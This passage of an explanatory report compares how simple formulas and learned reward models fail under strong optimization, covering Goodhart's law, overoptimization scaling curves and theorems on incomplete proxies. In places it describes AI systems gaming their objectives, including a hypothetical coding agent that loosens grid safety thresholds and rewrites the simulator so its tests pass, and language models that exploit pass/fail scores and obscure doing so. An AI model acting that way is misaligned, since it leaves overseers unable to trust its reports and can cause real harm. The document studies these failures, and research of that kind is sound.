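# Whether simple or complex value specifications fail worse under strong optimization

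## What are simple and complex value specifications, and what is strong optimization?

A value specification defines what an AI system is meant to pursue. It can be a formula, a written text or a scoring model learned from examples. A specification is simple or complex depending on how much information it takes to state. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have not settled which kind fails worse when a capable system optimizes it hard.

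Researchers have tried both simple and complex specifications for summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They had a simple measure of quality, ROUGE, which counts how many of the short word sequences in a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's version. They also trained a scoring model on tens of thousands of human judgments about which of two summaries was better (the full set has 64,832). To compare the two measures, the team drew up to 2,048 candidate summaries for a post, kept whichever scored highest, and asked people to judge the winners. Selection by ROUGE stopped helping sooner than selection by any of the learned models, and at a substantially lower level of human approval. But when the team trained a summarizer hard against an early version of the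 scoring model, the predicted quality kept rising while the labelers' opinion fell, until the two were anti-correlated.

Both specifications failed, and on this task the simple one failed first. This result comes from one formula, one task and models from 2020. The question for this report is whether the pattern holds in general, and for systems that search much harder than choosing from 2,048 candidates.

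### The written objective, the training signal and the learned goal

The "goal" of an AI system can mean the objective its designers write, the signal used to train it, or the tendencies it has after training. The summarizer's written objective, about a sentence long, was to convey the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary, in fewer than 48 tokens (word fragments). Training did not use that sentence directly. Labelers used it to judge summaries, another model learned to predict their judgments, and that model's score became the training signal for the summarizer. The finished summarizer has whatever tendencies this process produced, which nobody wrote down.

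Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named two alignment problems. Outer alignment means getting the training objective to match what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means getting the trained system's own objective to match the training objective. Their example is an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical reward throughout training, and the difference shows only when the agent meets a blue door and a red object that is not a door. They also warn that a trained system may have no goal of its own in any useful sense, just as a bottle cap keeps water in because someone designed it to, without searching for anything.

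A specification can be simple at one of these places and complex at another. The summarizer's written objective was short, but its training signal was a network with billions of parameters. In the maze, the signal and the mistaken goal can each be stated in one line. In Hubinger and colleagues' analogy with evolution, the signal is simple and the result is complex. Natural selection favours, roughly, whatever spreads an organism's genes, but it produced humans, who care about many things, mostly other than spreading their genes. They call the analogy evocative and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The claim that "simple goals are dangerous" is therefore incomplete, because "simple" could describe the text, the signal or the result.

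### Simplicity as description length

The standard measure of a specification's simplicity is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. A rule that counts passed tests has a short description, while a scoring model with billions of learned weights has a long one unless a shorter program gives the same scores.

An objective's description length depends on the language it is written in. The difference between any two general-purpose programming languages is bounded, because adding a translator of fixed size lets a program written in one run in the other. But the translator may be longer than a short objective, so changing the language can change which of two goals is simpler. In a language of raw pixel values, "something red" takes one line, while "a door" takes a whole program for recognizing doors. In a language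 that already has a word for doors, the two descriptions are about the same length.

Something similar holds for the concepts a system already has. A model trained on human writing can attach some meaning to the phrase "what humans value", which is seventeen characters long, but describing what the phrase refers to takes more than that. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, argues this using the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, from life, knowledge and friendship to adventure and a good reputation. It claims that nobody could encode this list in a page of Python, because many of the items have no short definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones.

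Arbital restricts the claim to object-level specifications, which state directly what to bring about, and exempts "meta" ones, which tell a system to find out what people want. Its extreme case is a hypothetical program of perhaps a hundred states that re-runs whole evolutionary histories until a species much like humanity appears, then reads off its values. By description length, that would be a very simple specification of human values, but it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. A short pointer moves the complexity into the system that has to work out what the pointer refers to, and that system can make mistakes.

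This happens in practice too. BLEU, a close relative of ROUGE, scores a text by how much it overlaps with reference texts in runs of one to four words, and penalizes short texts. The formula fits on one line. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that when BLEU was given five reference answers per question, written by other language models, it picked the same winner as human users in 74.2% of comparisons. A reward model with 27 billion parameters agreed with them in 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures). With a single reference from a weak model, BLEU's agreement dropped to 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer (65.1%). The formula was the same in both cases, and most of what made BLEU a good measure was in the references. Whether BLEU with references is simple therefore depends on whether the references count as part of the specification, and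 it seems right to count them.

Description length is easily confused with a second quantity, the amount of information a specification carries about the designer's true preferences. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures specifications this way, in bits. The designer has to communicate at least that many bits, whether through hand-written code, a set of human choices or a written constitution. A long specification can carry none of this information. For example, a neural network with random weights takes an enormous number of bits to write down, but none of them are about what anyone wants. Complexity therefore doesn't help by itself, but it does help when the extra bits come from the people whose values are at stake.

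In this report, a "simple" value specification is short to state and a "complex" one is long, relative to a given language or to concepts the system already has. For goals inside a trained network, there are several competing measures of complexity.

### Reward, reward models and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output or takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training then makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The system's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible reply to each prompt.

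The reward can come from a formula such as ROUGE or from a reward model, which is a model trained on judgments to score outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to assign each summary a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicted the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first summary to the second. Either way, the reward is a proxy, meaning the objective that training optimizes rather than the one people intend.

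Goodhart's law is popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with exam scores, which are a proxy for knowledge. Students who know more generally score higher, but a student with a strong enough incentive may also cheat, which raises the score without adding knowledge.

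Goodhart's law has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the proxy stops being informative, so further optimization does not improve the intended objective. In the stronger form, the intended objective begins to fall while the proxy still rises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "overoptimization" for the stronger form in learned models, and this report uses it the same way for any proxy. The extreme case is perverse instantiation, in which a system satisfies the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

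### Measuring how hard a system optimizes

Saying that one proxy breaks "sooner" than another requires a scale for the amount of optimization. The usual scale is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy before and after. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Changing a fair coin into one that always lands heads gives a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the quantity as how much optimization has taken place. It also gives an easy case, in which outputs are discarded until one falls in a chosen set, and the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. Requiring an output from the top thousandth therefore gives a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

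The cleanest way to apply a known dose is best-of-n selection, which is what the ROUGE comparison used: draw n outputs, score them all, keep the best. The standard formula for its divergence is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

and it follows in a few steps. Rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and for the winning draw the average of ln u is −1/n. For n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999, about 5.9 nats. That is a nat less than the cost of insisting on the top thousandth, since the best of a thousand draws misses the top thousandth more than a third of the time. The scale is logarithmic, so large increases in effort look small on it. Gao and colleagues went up to n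 = 60,000 and reached about 10 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible outputs, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the likeliest output. For n = 1,000, the formula is accurate to within 0.2 nats if no output has a probability above one in ten million. That should usually be true of whole paragraphs, but it is never true of yes-or-no answers.

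A more serious weakness of KL divergence as a common scale is that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that one should not use it to compare different optimization methods. When they plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence can therefore make a policy trained with reinforcement learning look far more strongly optimized than it is. Stiennon and colleagues trained one summarizer to a divergence of 250, which best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach.

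Designers often limit divergence. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the reward in proportion to the log-ratio between the new policy and the old, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. A specification built from more data can support a looser limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons M used to train the reward model. Past K ≈ log M, more optimization mostly risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many human judgments would then support only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. The derivation unrealistically assumes that the reward of each response is independent of every other's, but the predicted dependence on M fits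 well with experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human judges.

None of these amounts of optimization is clearly "strong" in the sense that worries people. Strong optimization means search powerful enough to reach options far outside the range people considered when they wrote or checked the proxy. Best-of-1,000 can make any given output at most a thousand times likelier, so an output that the model would have produced once in a billion tries still turns up at most once in a million. The theoretical limit is the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model, which knows its environment fully and picks whichever policy maximizes the proxy. Most measurements come from mild optimization, even though most fears are about the strong kind.

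### Four meanings of "worse"

One specification can fail worse than another in at least four ways, and arguments about simple and complex goals often slide between them.

Optimizing a proxy reward harder can lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues ran many experiments in small simulated environments, each with a true reward and a proxy that differed from it to some degree. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder.

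One specification can also fail worse than another by losing more when it fails, which is a separate measurement. Karwowski and colleagues score the worst possible policy 0 and the best 1, and record the drop from the peak to the end of optimization. The baseline matters because a system may fall far from its peak and still leave everyone better off than before they switched it on. Marklund and colleagues call a result a "catastrophe" only if it falls below a threshold. That threshold can be no higher than what a policy with no information would achieve, so doing nothing or acting at random would have been better.

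The failure can also start at a lower level of optimization. This is the clearest criticism of ROUGE in the summarization experiment, and the comparison is fair because the experiment used the same optimization method for every metric.

Finally, a failure can be worse because it is harder to notice or reverse, and here the learned model looks worse than the formula. Anyone can read the definition of ROUGE and see that it rewards shared wording. To find the reward model's bias towards long summaries, the researchers had to ask people to improve summaries and then test the model on the edits. When an edit shortened a summary, the larger model preferred the improved version 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with about 76% for humans.

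A short objective can still fail in ways that are hard to see. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures look excellent, and the operators may learn of the problem only from a blackout.

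## How does maximizing a simple objective go wrong?

The software agent that loosened the grid's safety thresholds raised the numbers its operators had chosen to measure. A simple objective leaves out most of what people care about, and a strong optimizer will usually sacrifice those things whenever doing so raises its score. Thought experiments made this point first, but later theorems are more useful because they come with explicit conditions. Where those conditions fail, a simple objective may do no harm.

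### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples of perverse instantiation is an AI given the final goal of making people smile by programmers who picture it telling jokes. A commentary published by the think tank IEET explains that people apply biases and filters to such a goal without noticing, and that an AI may lack them. A joke makes some people smile for a few seconds, while paralysing everyone's facial muscles into a permanent beam makes everybody smile all the time, so the second plan meets the literal goal much better. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, mentions that an AI could also act through people's neurochemistry, which likewise bypasses the things that usually make them happy.

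Bostrom counts perverse instantiation among the "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction. These failures can happen only if somebody first succeeds in building an agent of unprecedented competence. A weak system with the same goal would probably tell jokes, because it would have no more effective method.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an "Outcome Pump", a device with no intelligence that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. Its user therefore experiences only the histories in which it did not reset. In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while his mother is inside. The pump does not accept English, so he holds up a photograph of her, lets the pattern matcher pick out her body, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body away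 from the centre at great speed. If he had ruled this out by making the pump reset whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume, she would instead have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck.

He wanted his mother to go on living, but he asked for distance. Each patch rules out one bad outcome and leaves others possible, and a complete set of patches would have to include his judgment of every possible course of events. He also wanted her unburned and not traumatized, and would have preferred that the family dog live too. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and he takes that morality to have a large but finite description length. In a note added in May 2024, he stressed that the argument is about how much information has to go into the system's goals, and was never about whether a superintelligence could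 understand human values.

If Yudkowsky is right, moderately complex specifications fail too, since a wish with eight clauses fails in the same way as a wish with one. But his story depends on whether the wish keeps rewarding extra distance. The pump multiplies each outcome's ordinary probability by the chance of not resetting. Suppose firefighters have one chance in ten of carrying the mother out, and an explosion has one chance in a million of throwing her clear. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if its chance of not resetting is more than 100,000 times that of the rescue. A wish for as much distance as possible can create that difference, but a wish for her to be across the street, with no credit for going further, gives both outcomes the same chance of not resetting, so the rescue stays 100,000 times likelier.

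One defence of simple objectives is that designers can cap them. The cap works here because ordinary rescue was already fairly likely. If the street is empty and the ordinary chance of rescue is one in ten million, the explosion is ten times more likely than the rescue, with or without the cap. A capped objective is about as safe as the usual ways of achieving it, which is reassuring for everyday tasks but much less so for tasks that nobody has managed before.

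### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the story into a model. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, all of which a person values. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of them, with J smaller than L. The model makes these assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better for the person.
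- More of any attribute always uses up more of a limited shared resource, such as money or attention.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, its floor.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as the resource allows, by whatever route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. To see why, suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the supposed final state did not maximize it.

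A case with two attributes shows the effect on the person. Let a and b share ten units, so that a + b = 10, let the person's utility be U = ln a + ln b, and let the proxy count only a. If the robot starts at a = 1, its progress looks like this:

| a (the proxy) | b (omitted) | U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

At first, increasing the proxy helps because the person has too little of a. Past the even split, each further unit of a lowers utility overall. By a = 9, utility is back to its starting level, and the last 11% of the proxy's rise, from 9 to 9.99, loses four times as much utility as the person gained in the first half of the table. If b has no minimum, the loss has no limit.

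The second theorem states when this has to happen. The condition is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both affordable and at least that good form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and any level of utility, maximizing the proxy eventually takes the person below that level if an omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The choice of optimization algorithm makes no difference. They illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each one eventually left total utility below its starting point.

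Adding detail to the proxy does not remove the problem. If ten attributes share 100 units and utility is the sum of their logarithms, the best allocation gives each attribute 10 units, for a utility of 23.03. When the proxy includes only nine of the attributes, all correctly weighted, the robot still drains the tenth, because every unit it takes from there raises the proxy. Utility is 19.36 when the tenth attribute has 0.1 units and 14.76 when it has 0.001. It falls without limit as the tenth approaches zero, so by the theorem's standard the nine-attribute proxy is no safer than a proxy with one attribute.

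Extra detail does help when every attribute has a floor. If no attribute can fall below 0.1, the nine-attribute proxy ends at 19.36, while a one-attribute proxy drives the other nine to the floor and ends at −16.13. So whether a nearly complete specification is nearly as good as a complete one depends on how bad the outcome is when the missing attribute reaches its minimum.

The first theorem gives simple objectives a second defence. Whatever the formula omits will fall to its minimum, so anyone who can read the proxy can predict what the robot will sacrifice before switching it on. City planners who want to maximize traffic speed, for example, can check whether the formula includes pedestrian safety. Nobody can read a reward model this way. But checking a formula only reveals an omission if the reader thinks to look for it, as the mother's son failed to do with the gas main.

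### When maximizing a proxy does no harm

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example uses the same kind of trade-off on a different scale. True utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy is x alone. Maximizing the proxy sets y to zero and gives a utility of about 4.25. Someone who starts at (3, 3), with utility 6, is worse off, while someone who starts at (2, 2), with utility 4, ends up slightly better off because the lower limit on y caps the loss. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harm from benefit.

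The second theorem's compactness assumption is too strong. It excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though optimizing a proxy for such a function can still make things much worse.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so maximizing the proxy never reaches the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today, so maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. His example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. A small drop in the significance of each paper is tolerable, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it.

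These conditions explain the worry better than compactness does, and they help show when a proxy is harmless. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The proxy ignores x, so the robot reduces x to its minimum. This also maximizes true utility, since each unit moved from x to y gains two and loses one. Diminishing returns cause most of the trouble in the earlier cases, because they make the last unit of a neglected attribute very valuable. Without diminishing returns, a crude proxy can reach its maximum at the same point as true utility.

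Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. Ideal loss compares the proxy's outcome with the best possible one, and actual loss compares it with the status quo. For the person who starts at (2, 2), the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is about −0.25, which is a gain. If writing down the true objective would reduce that person's utility by more than 2.4, the proxy is the better choice. People regularly use crude measures for this reason, often sensibly. Neth's results, like the theorems behind them, describe where optimization ends but not how soon the damage starts.

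Changing the robot's behaviour can also remove the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. In the two-attribute case, a robot that starts at (3, 3) with four units unused can raise a to 7 but can't touch b, so utility rises from 2.20 to 3.04 with the same proxy. They then let the person revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover the attributes that matter most and least at that moment, while the robot holds the rest constant. Under further smoothness assumptions, this process converges to the best feasible state.

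Neth objects that both remedies require knowledge people lack. Someone who could measure every attribute, and how much each matters, would hardly need a proxy. He prefers a looser policy of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only that people can tell whether things are improving or worsening, and that the system lets them switch it off. If the damage comes late or has several possible causes, people may be unable to tell even that.

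### Which simplifications are safe

Besides omitting things, a proxy can simplify by, for example, giving equal weight to things of unequal value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a general test. They call two reward functions "hackable" if the two functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

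Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that weights all three rooms equally is also safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details as long as together they do not outweigh any single detail it keeps.

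With three rooms, there are eight cleaning plans and 28 pairs of plans, so someone could check a proxy against all of them by hand. This is the best case for a simple objective of limited scope.

The safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else scores 1 both on the proxy that ignores the kitchen and by the owner's values. A policy that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 on that proxy but 1.9 by the owner's values, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

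Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy ends up there. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies. A reward function is a direction, and policies further along it score higher. If two rewards point in different directions, there is always a small step that goes forward along one and backward along the other. Policies that may randomize fill a solid region, so such a step leads to another available policy. Two rewards can therefore be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

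The problem remains if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, because those sets are solid regions too. But Skalse and colleagues show that any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently allows some useful unhackable proxy, though the choice of proxies can be narrow. For example, in an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, a simplified reward can tie exactly one pair of policies, but tying three of them ties all four.

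This proof does not depend on the length of the reward function. A reward model with billions of weights fails the test just as a one-line formula does, unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward would. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment.

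The test is strict, as they admit, and it ignores the size of a disagreement. A dishwashing reward counts as hackable because a policy that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty would score badly on it, even though a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to find that policy. The theorem therefore can't show that simple proxies fail worse than complex ones. It does show that adding detail to a specification doesn't make it safe to maximize without limit if it is still slightly wrong.

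The hackability result from Skalse and colleagues also weakens the argument that a simple objective can be made safe by keeping it narrow. Rewarding a system for one small task does not ensure that it will leave everything else alone. The owner's broad values still apply to whatever the system does in pursuit of the task, and the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for those values. Skalse and colleagues suggest limiting the policies available to the system or how hard it optimizes, and narrow wording alone does neither.

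### Extra detail that makes a proxy worse

Designers who worry that an objective is too sparse often add rewards for intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state for a reward of −1, reaches a goal state worth a large reward M, and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

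Let M be 100, and let the agent have a 1% chance per step of leaving the common state when it tries. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, as encouragement. A full round earns 101 in 102 steps under this proxy, slightly less than 1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns exactly 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore goes to the intermediate state and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average, because of a bonus one-hundredth as large as the reward for the goal.

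The faulty proxy here is no simpler than the true reward. A simpler proxy, which gave 100 for the goal and nothing for the other two states, would have led the agent to do exactly the right thing. The damage came from rewarding a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive to this mistake: the agent cannot return often to high-reward states, and it can linger in low-reward states that lead to them.

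Hand-written rewards have produced this failure repeatedly. In one boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting intermediate targets circled through the same ones over and over without finishing the lap. In a 1998 simulation, an agent rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination circled the destination indefinitely.

Learned rewards can fail this way too. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to choose the one that seems likely to lead to more reward later, but the standard method assumes they are judging only the reward so far. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the method learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward, and that this produces the worst outcome in the three-state example. Other researchers saw something similar when they used human feedback to train an agent to play the video game Montezuma's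 Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung instead of continuing to the key.

By contrast, Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, that a chess player's goal can be written exactly: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen matters only so far as it helps the player win, so adding points for captured pieces would make the specification longer and worse. A simple objective is right when what people want is simple and they can state it, but few goals outside games are like this.

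### How present models game pass/fail scores

Developers commonly score a coding model by whether its program passes a set of automated tests. The score is either pass or fail, and it omits every attribute the tests don't check. Neth, citing experiments published in 2025, notes that language models exploit such scores in coding and problem solving and obscure the fact that they are doing so.

Cheating could greatly distort a measurement of a model's ability. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose also that the answer is 10 hours if runs in which the model cheated count as failures, and 200 hours if they count as successes. The larger figure comes from reading "passed" more literally.

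The two hypothetical figures for the same model differ by a factor of twenty only because of how cheating is counted. Optimizing the raw pass rate would reward cheating as well as honest work.

People can at least find this failure. A developer can read the tests, look for what they miss and write more. But the model can still give up whatever the tests still do not check, just as the robot with nine attributes out of ten could give up the tenth.

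## How does maximizing a complex learned objective go wrong?

Nobody can write a test for everything that makes an answer good, so developers often train a reward model on people's judgments. Its scores can reflect qualities nobody thought to list, such as tone or relevance. But a reward model also gives high scores to some bad outputs, and people usually don't know which ones until a search finds them.

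### Why search finds a reward model's errors

A reward model learns from people's choices between two outputs, as in the summarization experiment. The standard Bradley–Terry formula converts the model's scores for outputs A and B, r(A) and r(B), into a predicted probability that a person picks B:

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If B scores 1 higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When people chose B but the model had scored A higher, training raises r(B) and lowers r(A).

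Human comparisons directly constrain the scores of only the outputs that were compared. The network scores everything else by extrapolating from whatever features separated the preferred outputs from the rejected ones. If people usually preferred the longer answer, the model may score every long answer highly, including one too long for anyone to want to read. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

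Even small random errors matter once something selects for a high score. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution with mean zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other half of its score is luck. Picking the best of more answers raises the winner's quality and its luck together, so the score increasingly overstates the quality. But quality still rises. Errors of this well-behaved kind can't explain why quality eventually falls, which is what Gao and colleagues observed. They blame the fall mostly on outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between score and quality weakens or breaks. (Errors with a less convenient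 distribution can also do damage.)

A reward model may have billions of weights, but it returns a single number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as lossy compression, in which a valid proof and a convincing fake can get the same score. If the fake is easier to produce, training will tend to make fakes more common.

### The rise and fall of true quality

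Tracking the fall with human judges is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the truth, calling them the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold score. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now several generations old, so the shape of the curves is more useful today than the exact numbers.

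Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, and let R be the gold score, set to zero at the start. Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

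The best-of-n curve is a parabola, R = αd − βd². Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the curve peaks at a height of α²/4β. The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 5. For a better proxy with β = 0.1, the peak is twice as high and twice as far out, so the gold score reaches its maximum of 2.5 at the same distance where the worse proxy's gain has vanished.

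Doubling the distance from 2.5 to 5 raises the divergence from 6.25 to 25 nats, and the number of samples best-of-n needs from about 1,400 to about 200 billion. Halving β would therefore move the peak beyond anything best-of-n could reach in practice. Reinforcement learning easily goes that far. Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer to a divergence of 250 nats, a distance of almost 16.

The reinforcement-learning curve bends down more gently. Its slope is α − β log d − β, so it peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value of d. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinite slope.

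### What larger reward models changed

Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the best-of-n experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, α hardly changed, so almost all the benefit of a larger model came from a smaller β. With larger models, true quality rose higher and began to fall later. This is the best direct evidence that a richer learned objective can withstand more optimization. But the formulas still predict that true quality will eventually fall for any β above zero.

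Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the average prediction error was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner, contrary to their expectation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that more capable models will break their objectives faster, though two sizes are not enough to establish a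 trend. Penalizing divergence did not help, as it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

The synthetic judge can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as it did on one riddle from the experiment: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 answers, according to a proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge". The best of 1,000 was a muddled description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a negative gold score. The best of 30,000 described a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles. That answer's gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge.

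The gold judge therefore scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures how far the proxies depart from the gold judge, but not how far the gold judge departs from what people want. Human labelers also make mistakes that a policy can exploit. The proxies and the gold judge shared an architecture, so they may have shared errors that would not show up in the gold scores.

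### When a larger reward model makes things worse

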